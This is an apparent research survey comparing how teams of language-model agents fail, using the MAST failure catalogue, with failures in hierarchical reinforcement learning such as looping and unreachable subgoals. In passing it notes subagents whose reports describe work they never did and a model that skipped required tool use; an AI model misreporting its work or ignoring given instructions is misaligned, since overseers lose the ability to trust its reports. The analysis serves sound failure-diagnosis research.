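# How Teams of Language-Model Agents Fail, Compared with Failures in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning

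## Two kinds of delegation and how their failures can be compared

Hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL) and teams of language-model agents are two ways of getting software through a long task by splitting the work between levels. One level decides what to do next and another does it. In HRL the levels are control policies that learn by trial and error, usually in a game or a simulated robot. In an agent team they are language models, and they hand each other work in writing. HRL goes back to the early 1990s, and its researchers know a good deal about how it goes wrong. Agent teams are only a few years old. One widely used catalogue of their failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure modes from Cemri and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

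Some failures in teams of language-model agents resemble failures in hierarchical reinforcement learning. In both, the upper level may assign something the lower level cannot do, or a subtask may run long after it should have ended. If the failures have the same cause, a remedy from one field has a fair chance of working in the other; otherwise it will probably do nothing, and it may hide the real fault.

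### Managers and workers

In reinforcement learning an agent deals with its environment step by step. At each step it finds itself in some state (a robot's position and joint angles, say), takes an action, and receives the next state together with a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected return, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define in the standard way as a discounted sum of future rewards:

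G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps later counts for less than one percent of its original value, and the algorithm still has to identify which earlier choices led to it. HRL shortens the chain of decisions by having a higher-level policy, the manager, make a few decisions that each cover many steps, while a lower-level policy, the worker, chooses the individual steps.

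Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed one such design, feudal learning, in 1993: the manager sets subgoals and the worker earns reward for reaching them. A simple modern version is HIRO, the system that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested on a simulated four-legged "ant". The ant had to get through mazes, in one task by pushing a block out of the way. Every c steps HIRO's manager observes the state s and issues a subgoal g, a wanted change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. The worker chooses the movements. After a step that leads to the state s′ it receives

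r = −‖s + g − s′‖,

which is minus the distance between where the manager wanted the ant and where the ant now is. Suppose the target lies three units east and four units north. Standing still earns −5, covering the eastward part earns −4, and arriving earns 0. The worker gets this reward whether or not the subgoal was a sensible one. The manager collects the environment's own reward over the c steps and learns from it which subgoals pay.

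Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, made the subgoal a direction rather than a point, because a worker can push the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. They also relaxed Dayan and Hinton's rule that the reward for the overall task should be hidden from the worker completely. Their worker maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the return from the task and Rᴵ is the return for following subgoals, so α determines how far the worker follows a subgoal that the task itself does not reward. The subgoal reaches the worker through a linear map with no constant term, which removes the only way the network could have learned to ignore the manager.

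Options divide the task differently. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩: a set I of states in which it may start, a policy π that picks the actions while it runs, and a termination function β that gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a robot's grasping option might start when an object is near and end when the hand holds it. In the simplest arrangement, the manager picks an option, waits until it ends, and picks again. The terms manager and worker come from feudal learning, but they also fit here, with the option's policy as the worker.

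*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) distinguishes the two designs by their rewards. A feudal worker has a separate reward for progress towards its subgoal, while an option accumulates the task's reward until it ends. In practice, many methods also give each option its own reward, which blurs the distinction. How a subtask ends matters more for the study of failures. HIRO's manager issues a new subgoal after c steps regardless of what has happened, while an option with a learned termination function runs until that function ends it, which can be at the wrong time.

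### Orchestrators and subagents

In an agent team, an orchestrator assigns work to subagents. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, built a fairly typical team for questions whose answers are spread across files, databases and the web. The orchestrator has no tools. It splits the question into subtasks and sends each to a subagent that specialises in files, Python, database queries or search. The subagent works in its own context (the text a model is given to produce its next step) and sends back a condensed result. A verifier, also a language model, then accepts the result or sends the work back.

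The vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits a team of language-model agents fairly well. Cemri and colleagues define an agent by its prompt (the initial state), the conversation so far (the state), and its interactions with the environment, such as tool calls (the actions). The delegating agent gives the subgoal as a paragraph of instructions, and the agent that receives it returns a written report.

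Several groups have formalized the similarity between the two kinds of delegation. *Multi²* (2026) models a planning agent and an acting agent, both language models, as decision processes in which each agent sees only part of the state. The planner produces a subgoal from a task description and an observation, and the other agent acts on the observation and the subgoal. This resembles HIRO, except that the subgoals are words rather than vectors. *HiPER* (2026) starts from options instead. At each step, a binary variable records whether the agent keeps its current plan or replaces it, which serves as the termination function. Klissarov and colleagues argue that language models are naturally able to represent policies whose goals are stated in words. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe HRL as delegation inside a single agent, between the feudal manager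 and worker. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reviews boss-and-worker teams of language models and HRL under one heading.

A shared formalism is weak evidence about why a team fails, because almost any system that acts step by step fits a decision process once its whole history counts as the state. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, is more cautious and treats options only as an analogy for what an orchestrator does. Zhang lists seven differences between language-model teams and classical multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which multiple agents learn in one environment. Several of these differences also separate agent teams from HRL.

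The most important difference is that a language-model manager gives its instructions in language. In HIRO, a distance formula fixes the meaning of each subgoal, so the worker may fall short of it but cannot misread it. "Find the latest sales figures" can be read in several ways, and no formula measures how close a subagent came to the intended one. A feudal worker also has a linear map that keeps it responsive to its manager. Nothing in a subagent's architecture does the same, so a subagent can read its instructions and do something else.

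Subagents' reports to the orchestrator are also free-form. HIRO's manager observes the state directly, but an orchestrator often knows only what the subagent wrote, and that report can omit a crucial fact or describe work the subagent never did.

The number of agents can also change during a run. Moonshot reported that the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system could create up to 100 subagents, and a learned policy, rather than a setting, determines how many it creates. To represent a changing number of agents, Zhang has to extend the usual formal model with actions that create and remove them.

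Finally, subagents are already trained when they join a team. A HIRO worker starts untrained and learns its behavior by pursuing the manager's subgoals, whereas a language model brings general competence and existing habits. Sourati and colleagues gave seven models identical tools and instructions and tested them outside any team. GPT-5.5 answered 54 percent of the questions without using any tools, although its prompt told it to compute values from the data. When a subagent behaves this way, the cause may lie in its training long before it joined the team.

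### Tests for a counterpart

A failure in one kind of system and a failure in the other are counterparts if they arise at the same point between the levels and from the same cause. They are partial counterparts if they arise at the same point but from different causes.

In delegation, the upper level chooses a subtask and passes it down, the lower level carries it out and stops, and a result comes back. Someone then has to judge the result and work out which decision led to it. The step where things went wrong is usually easy to find in the trace, which is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results.

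Causes are harder to compare, because a trace records what an agent did but seldom why. If the fix that cures a failure in HRL also cures a similar-looking failure in an agent team, that is evidence of a common cause, and the narrower the fix, the stronger the evidence. A step limit ends any loop, so its success reveals almost nothing about the cause. If restoring a single deleted line to the transcript stops the loop, we learn something about the cause. When a remedy fails to carry over, that is weaker evidence against a common cause, since someone may have implemented it badly. Remedies may also transfer from agent teams to HRL. Tomašev and colleagues point out that HRL has no explicit mechanism for handling the failure of a lower-level policy, which is what a verifier is meant to do in an agent team.

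*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) sorts failures in this way. It studies teams whose agents answer to different people and keep their information private, and it maps its catalogue of failures onto MAST. A failure is "shared" if it occurs in both settings, "sharper" if it is more acute in the new one, "reframed" if its meaning changes there, and "native" if MAST has nothing like it. But both catalogues describe language models. HRL differs more from either setting, so similar descriptions are less reliable evidence that the failures themselves are similar.

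### A hard case: the repeated step

MAST has a failure mode called step repetition, in which an agent redoes something it has already finished. An obvious candidate for a counterpart in reinforcement learning is a deterministic policy that gets stuck in one state. A policy maps states to actions, so if an action leaves the state unchanged, the policy will keep choosing that action forever. The fault lies in the policy, and the natural fix is more or better training.

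This explanation is hard to apply to a language-model agent, whose state is the conversation so far. Every tool call adds to the conversation, so the agent never returns to the same state as long as the record is complete. If it repeats a search, either the record of the first search is missing or the model failed to use that record.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, distinguished between these two explanations. They count a loop whenever an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation. One of their agents, which had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, ran the same search three times because it never marked the server that the search had found. Long histories do not fit into a model's context, so the software around an agent often replaces the older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories compressed this way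 and stopped each one just before the agent's next move. They prepared two versions of each, one with the record of the latest finished call and one without it, and sampled the next move eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it.

A truncated transcript can produce a loop. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose faults in cloud systems, has a label for repetition across turns and describes such repetition as typically following truncation.

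But a good part of the looping comes from the model's policy rather than from truncation. Qwen3-8B, the small open model in the main experiments, looped in 57.3 percent of runs with summaries and in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history in context. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, it repeated a call that appeared word for word in its context. Summaries that kept an explicit list of past actions hardly helped, with loops in 52.0 to 62.7 percent of runs.

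Training lowered the rate far more than two better compression methods, which brought it down only to about 46 percent. The DeLoop method uses the agent's own runs to train the model to prefer the first later step that breaks a loop over each repeated call. This lowered the rate from 57.3 to 6.1 percent. A penalty for loops within reinforcement learning, which is closer to what an HRL researcher would try, lowered it to 15.0 percent. A filter that refused repeated calls did not make the model less inclined to propose them. The model proposed a finished call in 71.3 percent of tasks with the filter and 69.8 percent without it.

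However, training succeeded on compressed histories, where records really were missing. This may be partly because it shortened the runs from an average of 15 steps to fewer than five, which left less history to lose. A remedy can work without addressing the original cause, so a shared remedy is evidence of a shared cause but doesn't prove one.

Other faults can produce much the same trace. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines the code that repeatedly calls the model. Without an effective limit on that cycle, a loop that began for any reason can continue indefinitely. Sourati and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.5, working from a condensed history, recorded its answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions "verifying" it. This was a failure of termination, since the agent already had the result and did not stop.

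Repetition may not always be a fault. In the traces that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) analyses, Gemini 3 Flash showed step repetition in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones, which suggests that some of it is ordinary exploration. Chen and colleagues found the opposite association across six models, where 59.5 percent of runs with loops failed, against 33.4 percent of runs without. A difference in definitions helps reconcile the two results, since MAST's label depends on a judgement that the agent made no progress, while Chen and colleagues count only exact repeats that return nothing new. Task difficulty may also explain part of the association Chen and colleagues found, because hard tasks take longer and give an agent more chances to loop. Their data do weigh against the claim in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* that step repetition presupposes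 a shared process and does not arise when each agent holds its own context, because the agents they studied looped while working alone in their own contexts.

Step repetition therefore has a full counterpart in the looping policy when the record of the earlier step is still in the context and the model repeats the step anyway. If the record is no longer in the context, the looping policy is only a partial counterpart. The failure is then closer to that of an agent that sees part of the state and has not retained the rest, a problem that reinforcement learning addresses with better memory. Vezhnevets and colleagues, for example, gave their manager a recurrent network designed to hold information over long periods. The label "step repetition" covers both cases, so one has to check the trace to see whether the record was in the context when the model repeated the step.

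### Failures of training and failures of running

The main objection to comparing the two fields is that HRL's best-known failures are failures of learning, whereas the teams in the catalogues never learned together. In HIRO, for example, the same subgoal leads to different movements early and late in the worker's training, so what the manager has learned about that subgoal goes out of date. This is non-stationarity, and the worker stops causing it as soon as its policy stops changing. In the teams that Cemri and colleagues examined, developers wrote the prompts and started the runs, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, had already finished training, so this kind of non-stationarity could not occur.

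To answer the objection, we need to distinguish failures of training, which arise because policies are changing or because a reward has changed them for the worse, from failures of running, which occur between policies that stay fixed. The two overlap in time. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that options learned from the task reward alone tend to degenerate, so that either one option takes over the whole task or the manager switches options at every step. Freezing the policies at that point does not help, because they have already learned the faulty behavior. A prompted orchestrator might also hand a whole task to one subagent, but the likeness would be partial because no shared learning process would have caused it.

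The objection is correct about the early catalogues, so the absence of training failures from them doesn't show that agent teams are immune to such failures. But it is now a much weaker reason to give up the comparison, because developers have begun to train orchestrators with reinforcement learning. Zhang names Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator that sets an intermediate objective, breaks it into subtasks, picks an agent for each from a pool, and then decides whether to begin another round or answer. It is unclear how common such training is among commercial products. According to Zhang, readers can't tell from the public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code whether coordination between agents is itself a target of training.

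For teams that learn, the comparison suggests predictions that researchers can test. HIRO's difficulty with a changing worker should appear if the orchestrator and subagents learn at the same time, but not if only the orchestrator learns, because the subagents' behaviour then stays stable.

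## How the failures of language-model teams were catalogued

The names for failures of agent teams usually come from MAST. Cemri and colleagues built it by reading transcripts, so it is better at recording what teams visibly did than at explaining why they did it, although its category names sound like explanations.

### From transcripts to failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* uses grounded theory, a social-science method in which researchers derive categories from their material rather than choosing them beforehand. Six annotators with experience of agent systems read more than 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours labelling. They labelled each passage where something went wrong, compared the label with those they already had, and continued until they found nothing new in further traces. They then grouped the labels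 into failure modes and the modes into categories.

The traces came from five frameworks, more than 30 from each. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent has a planner that directs agents for navigating, editing and running code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general toolkit for building teams, and the researchers ran it on mathematics problems. They took ordinary tasks from the benchmarks each system was meant for, without seeking out especially hard ones.

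To check that different readers would apply the catalogue the same way, three of the annotators independently labelled five traces using the draft definitions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24. They discussed every disagreement and split, merged, rewrote or dropped failure modes until they reached a consensus, then tried the new definitions on fresh traces. After three rounds and 15 traces, they reported a kappa of 0.88.

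Some of the boundaries could easily have been drawn differently. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier workshop paper from the same project, used four annotators and listed 18 failure modes in four categories, one of which was "organizational breakdowns". The later catalogue has 14 modes in three categories and no longer includes that category.

### What the agreement scores mean

Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what they would manage by chance:

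κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of judgements on which they agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction for chance agreement matters a great deal for MAST, because most modes are absent from most traces. Cemri and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label traces that people had already labelled, and it matched the human judgements 94 percent of the time. If the model and the human each marked a mode as present in 15 percent of cases at random, both would say "present" in about 2 percent of cases and "absent" in about 72 percent, so they would agree nearly three quarters of the time. After correcting for that much chance agreement, 94 percent agreement gives a kappa of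 about 0.77, which is the figure the researchers report.

The same raw agreement can yield a much higher kappa when chance agreement is lower. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) sorted 18 of MAST's traces into four groups of their own and agreed on 17, again 94 percent. Chance agreement with four groups was only about 31 percent, so their kappa was 0.92.

The human annotators' score of 0.88 is good, but the three of them had just spent some ten hours settling their disagreements, so an outsider with only the written definitions might do worse. Fifteen traces also contain few examples of the rarer modes. The definitions did hold up on two systems that the researchers had kept out of the development work, Magentic-One and OpenManus, where they report a kappa of 0.79.

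Using the model as annotator, Cemri and colleagues could label far more traces than people could read. The dataset they released with the final version of the paper has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, produced with models including GPT-4o, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. Each trace needs 14 judgements, or about 23,000 in all. If the model errs on 6 percent of them, as it did in the comparison with human labels, well over a thousand are wrong. Those errors hardly matter for a common failure mode, but they could outnumber the real cases of a very rare one.

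### The 14 modes and their shares

The table gives the modes in the final version, with the share of all labels that each one received.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2) | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8 |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5 |
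| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work without progress | 15.7 |
| | Loss of conversation history | Earlier context drops out and the agent proceeds without it | 2.8 |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognize that it should stop | 12.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2 |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead although something is unclear | 6.8 |
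| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the assigned task | 7.4 |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that others need | 0.8 |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9 |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned it should do | 13.2 |
| Task verification (23.5) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2 |
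| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2 |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place and passes a wrong result | 9.1 |

The shares add up to 100, so they divide up the labels and don't directly measure how many runs went wrong in a given way. If 100 runs carry 300 labels between them and 60 of the runs show step repetition, its share is 20 percent, although it occurred in 60 percent of the runs. A failure's share can also fall while the failure stays just as common, because the annotator found more of something else. Frameworks whose runs tend to collect more labels also count for more in the total.

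The totals differ between versions of the paper. The April 2025 version, based on about 200 traces, put the three categories at 42, 37 and 21 percent. A diagram of the method in that version shows 37, 31 and 31 percent. The diagram is probably left over from the first version, of March 2025, since it uses that version's name for the first category, "Poor Specification". Verification's share thus went from 31 percent to 21 and then to 24 within a year. It shifted because the researchers used a different pool of traces, not because teams had changed much.

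Later papers still quote the April figures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a July 2026 review of agent failures, gives 42, 37 and 21 percent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes 79 percent of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model. That number appears to be the sum of the two larger April shares. The final version would make it 76.5 percent, but the interpretation is a bigger problem than this small difference. The 79 percent is the share of labels in two categories, and no annotator tested whether a better model would have avoided those failures.

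The same paper says that agent teams fail "in production" at rates between 41 and 87 percent, but those rates are MAST's benchmark results, ranging from AG2 on olympiad mathematics to AppWorld. Cemri and colleagues warn against using the rates to compare the systems, because they were tested on different benchmarks.

### How frameworks differ

The fairest comparison is between MetaGPT and ChatDev, since both imitate a software company and ran on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT completed 40 percent of the tasks and ChatDev 33 percent. When both used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had far fewer system-design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev, but more verification failures.

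The difference is plausibly due to how the two systems are structured. In MetaGPT, each role follows a standard procedure and hands its product to the next, which leaves agents less room to stray from their tasks or misunderstand each other. ChatDev moves through phases of design, coding and quality assurance, and its agents spend more of the run checking. If this explanation is right, the benefits of a tight procedure and a separate checking phase are partly independent, and a team could have both.

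Configuration settings may explain part of ChatDev's failure profile. Ishfaq and Melo read 13 ChatDev runs that carried an inter-agent label and could not attribute any of them cleanly to one agent's misjudgement of another. Often a configuration setting was at least partly responsible. The user had asked for a command-line program, but the framework had inserted a parameter that called for a graphical interface, so the programmer agent seemed to ignore the user's requirement. Such a setting can produce the same failure in many runs, and a tally of labels will make it look like a general weakness of the team.

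Such differences are hard to attribute to team structure with confidence, because frameworks also differ in their prompts, their tools and how much each agent can see. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to hold these constant by running five ways of organizing agents on 100 prediction-market questions, with the same model, tools and prompt template. The results were in the expected direction for three of their five advance predictions, but no difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They measured forecast quality rather than failure modes, but if 100 questions were too few to separate five arrangements, a comparison of failure profiles based on a few dozen runs also deserves some caution.

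### MAST on newer models

The models in MAST's dataset date from 2023 to 2025, and some were weak even then. Ishfaq and Melo coded 217 MetaGPT runs with an inter-agent label, of which 86 used CodeLlama. Many of those 86 consisted largely of echoed prompts and repetitive question-and-answer exchanges, which would probably be uncommon in a current team.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used the catalogue to label 310 runs of somewhat newer models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B). The agent had to find the cause of an outage in a cloud system from the system's alerts, logs and metrics. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports further rates from what appear to be the same runs, and the table combines the rates from both papers.

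| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall of the true causes | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

The strongest model's failed runs had fewer faults each. According to Sebin and colleagues, a failed Gemini run typically results from one isolated fault, such as a bad check at the end. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, a small early mismatch between reasoning and action tends to lead to a broken instruction and then to complete derailment. If that is right, many of the failures labelled in a weak model's run follow from the first error, and counting them equally exaggerates the number of separate problems to fix.

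None of this shows whether MAST's shares have changed. Sebin and colleagues give the proportion of runs in which a mode occurs, while MAST gives the proportion of labels that the mode accounts for. Sebin and colleagues also studied a single agent with tools, so even with the same measure, the comparison would have been between a single agent and a team.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that the three categories account for 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5 percent of the failures in its own runs, but these figures are almost certainly reprinted from MAST. They match MAST's final figures for all 14 modes, which independent data on different models and a different task would not do. The paper nevertheless uses them as evidence about its own agents, arguing that its new design removes two categories responsible for over two thirds of the failures observed.

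Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, and the gap for Gemini is very large, 66 percent against 14. But some of that gap follows from the definition. Any check that approved a wrong final answer was incorrect. When the answer is right, a final check that approved it was correct, so only an earlier mistake can count as incorrect verification. This mode would therefore be associated with failure even if checking had no influence on the result. Sebin and colleagues also list it once among the fatal flaws and once among those from which an agent can recover.

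### Symptoms, causes and category names

MAST lists both observable behaviors and their possible causes as failures. For example, it includes step repetition, which an annotator can see in the trace, and loss of conversation history, which can cause it. If an agent loses its history and then repeats a search, the run may get both labels for a single fault.

Some repetition is harmless, and Sebin and colleagues give the example of querying a metric again to see whether a service has recovered. But the vast majority of the repeated tool calls in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* were failed calls that the agent resent uncorrected, and the researchers found no case in which going back to old data was productive.

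The name "system design" is the most misleading part of the catalogue. The category has always held the same five modes, but it has had three names: Poor Specification, Specification Issues, and now System Design Issues. All three imply that the people who built the team are at fault. Yet one of the five modes, which accounts for 11.8 percent of all labels, is an agent's failure to follow a requirement it was given. The label is the same whether the requirement was vague, was buried in a long prompt, or was clear and the model just didn't follow it.

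Cemri and colleagues blame the design because organizations of capable people can fail badly when their structure is poor, and they expect the same of capable models. Their own changes to ChatDev improved its results by up to 15.6 percent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives stronger evidence that design matters, though for a single agent. It had an ordinary program, instead of the model, decide what to examine next and keep the records. GPT-5.1 had found the true cause in most of its attempts on only 11 percent of the problems, and with the program in place the same model did so on 89 percent. When the prompt merely described the procedure and left the model to follow it, the figure was 3 percent.

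But the model can matter too. The three models that Sebin and colleagues tested ran in the same agent software, yet the rate of lost history, a "system design" failure, ranged from zero with Gemini to 24 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. The most likely explanation is that the design demanded more than GPT-OSS-120B could handle but less than Gemini could, perhaps because the models can hold different amounts of text. If so, it is not very meaningful to ask whether the design or the model was at fault, though one can still ask which would be easier to change.

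"Inter-agent misalignment" has a similar problem, because much of it does not require a second agent. Its largest mode, the mismatch between reasoning and action, accounts for 13.2 of the category's 32.3 points and occurs when an agent does not follow its own conclusion. Sebin and colleagues found this mismatch in 92 percent of failed runs by Kimi K2 working alone. A single agent can also drift off its task or fail to ask about an unclear request. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input require a team by definition, and together they make up less than 3 percent of all labels.

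Ishfaq and Melo found the same weakness in a different way. They searched runs with an inter-agent label for examples in which one agent had failed to keep track of what another knew or intended. Of the 423 runs in their initial pool, 258 were AG2 runs on mathematics problems, in which an assistant writes code and its "partner" only executes it, so the partner has no knowledge or intentions to track. They checked eight of these runs, found this pattern in all eight, and set aside the other 250 on the assumption that they followed it too.

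They then coded 242 runs from the other frameworks and kept 39. In one of these, a programmer agent wrote a schedule with a clock time in a field that accepts only a whole hour, and the tester tested the schedule without questioning the format. Because so few runs were kept, the 32 percent share is a poor estimate of how often agents misunderstand each other. The other 203 labels were not necessarily wrong, since Ishfaq and Melo also required that the trace make clear what the better action would have been and support a question with a definite answer. A real misunderstanding can easily fail to meet those requirements.

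MAST's "system design" category would include both a manager setting an unreachable subgoal, which is an upper-level fault in HRL, and a worker ignoring a reachable one, which is a lower-level fault. A comparison with HRL therefore has to use individual failure modes, and often individual traces.

### Other ways to divide the errors

Other catalogues sort failures by the stage of the work. Albayaydh and colleagues gathered more than sixty named types of error from 27 papers and sorted them into six groups: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and benchmark validity. They take some reassurance from the overlap between their groups and those of earlier catalogues, including MAST, but the overlap is looser than they suggest. They match MAST's verification failures partly with their group on benchmark validity, but an agent that fails to check its work and a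 benchmark that scores that work wrongly are different problems with different remedies.

ToolScan, one of the catalogues they review, stays at the level of the single tool call. It has seven types of error:

- too few calls
- repeated calls
- invented function names
- wrong argument names
- wrong argument types
- wrong argument values
- badly formatted output

An annotator can usually identify these failures by comparing the call with the tool's documentation, which takes much less judgement than deciding whether a task has derailed. But the list does not cover why the agent made the call. NoisyToolBench, which Albayaydh and colleagues also review, instead classifies what was missing or ambiguous in the user's instruction. It found that models usually invent a plausible value for a missing detail rather than asking for it.

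If an agent has to book a flight, has no date, and makes one up, ToolScan would record a wrong argument value, MAST would record a failure to ask for clarification, and NoisyToolBench would record an instruction with a missing detail. All three descriptions are correct, but NoisyToolBench's is closest to the source of the fault, which was there before the agent did anything. In an agent team, that instruction would often have come from an orchestrator.

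## Subgoals that are misread, out of reach or at odds with the overall goal

A subgoal can cause a task to fail even before the lower level acts. It may be unreachable, it may be reachable but bad for the task as a whole, or the lower level may misread what the upper level intended. HRL researchers have studied unreachable and harmful subgoals closely. MAST has no failure mode for either, and its closest entries mostly describe agents misunderstanding or not following an instruction.

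### Why managers set subgoals out of reach

A manager that learns from experience may still not find out what its worker cannot do. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. In their system, hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), the manager names a state and the worker has at most H actions to reach it. When the worker misses, HAC records the attempt as if the manager had asked for the state the worker did reach. The manager therefore learns a lot about nearby states but nothing about distant ones.

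But the manager has to choose among all possible subgoals. A neural network, the Q-function, estimates the return from each one, including distant states for which it has no data. Some of those estimates will be too high by chance, and a manager that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick one of them. When Levy and colleagues trained three-level agents without any safeguard, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in H actions. The Q-values of those subgoals were high, probably because no experience had lowered them.

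HAC addresses this with subgoal testing. In a fraction of cases (30 percent in the experiments), the worker has to follow its current policy exactly, without the random variation it normally adds to explore. If it still misses the subgoal, the manager receives a reward of −H. HAC keeps all Q-values between −H and 0, so this is the lowest value a subgoal can have. In one example, a robot allowed H = 5 actions stops short of a subgoal that is too far away, and the manager receives −5 for proposing it.

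The effect of testing a subgoal depends on which workers could reach it. If no worker could reach it in H actions, the penalty is the manager's only evidence about it, and its value falls to −H. If the current worker can already reach it, testing changes almost nothing. If only a better worker could reach it, its value falls slightly, because the relabelled attempts far outnumber the tests. The manager therefore learns to prefer subgoals the worker can reach now, without ruling out those it will be able to reach later.

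Turning off the random variation is important. When Levy and colleagues also tried penalizing every miss, including those that the worker's own exploration may have caused, the agents did significantly worse. The manager probably learned to set very close subgoals, which the worker is least likely to miss when it moves partly at random, but it takes more of them to cover the same distance.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), which describes the same algorithm, points out that the manager may get credit for a state in one episode, because the worker happened to reach it, and a penalty for the same state in the next. According to the paper, these conflicts should average out and become less common as the worker improves. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) uses subgoal testing in a different system and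 reports that it was effective there too.

The best evidence about the cause comes from a version of HAC that is designed for small, discrete problems and does no subgoal testing. Its manager uses a table of values instead of a neural network, and every entry starts out very low. An entry changes only with experience, so the manager never rates an untried subgoal highly. If low starting values are enough to prevent the fault, then overestimating untried subgoals probably caused it.

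### Restricting the manager to nearby states

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, steer the manager away from distant subgoals altogether. Their manager sets a new subgoal every k steps, and it should choose only states that lie within k steps of the current one. They define the distance between two states as the expected number of steps that the best possible policy needs to get from one to the other:

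d(s₁, s₂) = min over π of E[steps until π first reaches s₂ from s₁]

Straight-line distance would not work, because two points on either side of a wall can be close together and still many steps apart.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the manager loses nothing by choosing only nearby subgoals, even when the best subgoal is distant, provided that actions have predictable results, every state can be reached from every other, and the worker always takes a shortest path. Suppose the best subgoal is 20 steps away and the manager will replace it after five. The worker will cover only the first five steps of the route. The state it reaches by then is also a possible subgoal, and the same five actions are a shortest path to it, so the manager can choose that state instead.

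A real system does not know these distances. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a network on past trajectories to judge whether two states lie within k steps of each other, and they add a cost to the manager's objective:

η · max(d/k − 1, 0)

Here η sets how much the cost matters. A subgoal within k steps costs nothing, and one at twice that distance costs η.

They tested the method on five tasks, from small grid worlds to mazes for the simulated ant. It did better than HIRO on four and about as well on the fifth. It also did better than a variant that gave the manager a negative reward for distant subgoals, as HAC does. A negative reward only indicates that a subgoal was bad, whereas the network also provides a direction in which to move it. However, the variant used HAC's penalty without its tests of the worker, so the result does not show which full method is better.

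An adjacency constraint depends on what the best possible worker could reach in k steps, while a subgoal test depends on what the current worker does reach. Early in training, a worker may miss many subgoals that are well within k steps, and an adjacency constraint does not exclude those subgoals.

### Unreachable subtasks in agent teams

An orchestrator can make the same mistake by giving a subagent a job it lacks the tools, access or skill to do. The fault arises at the same point as in HRL, and I think the two failures are counterparts in cause as well, because in both the upper level has never seen the lower level fail at this kind of task.

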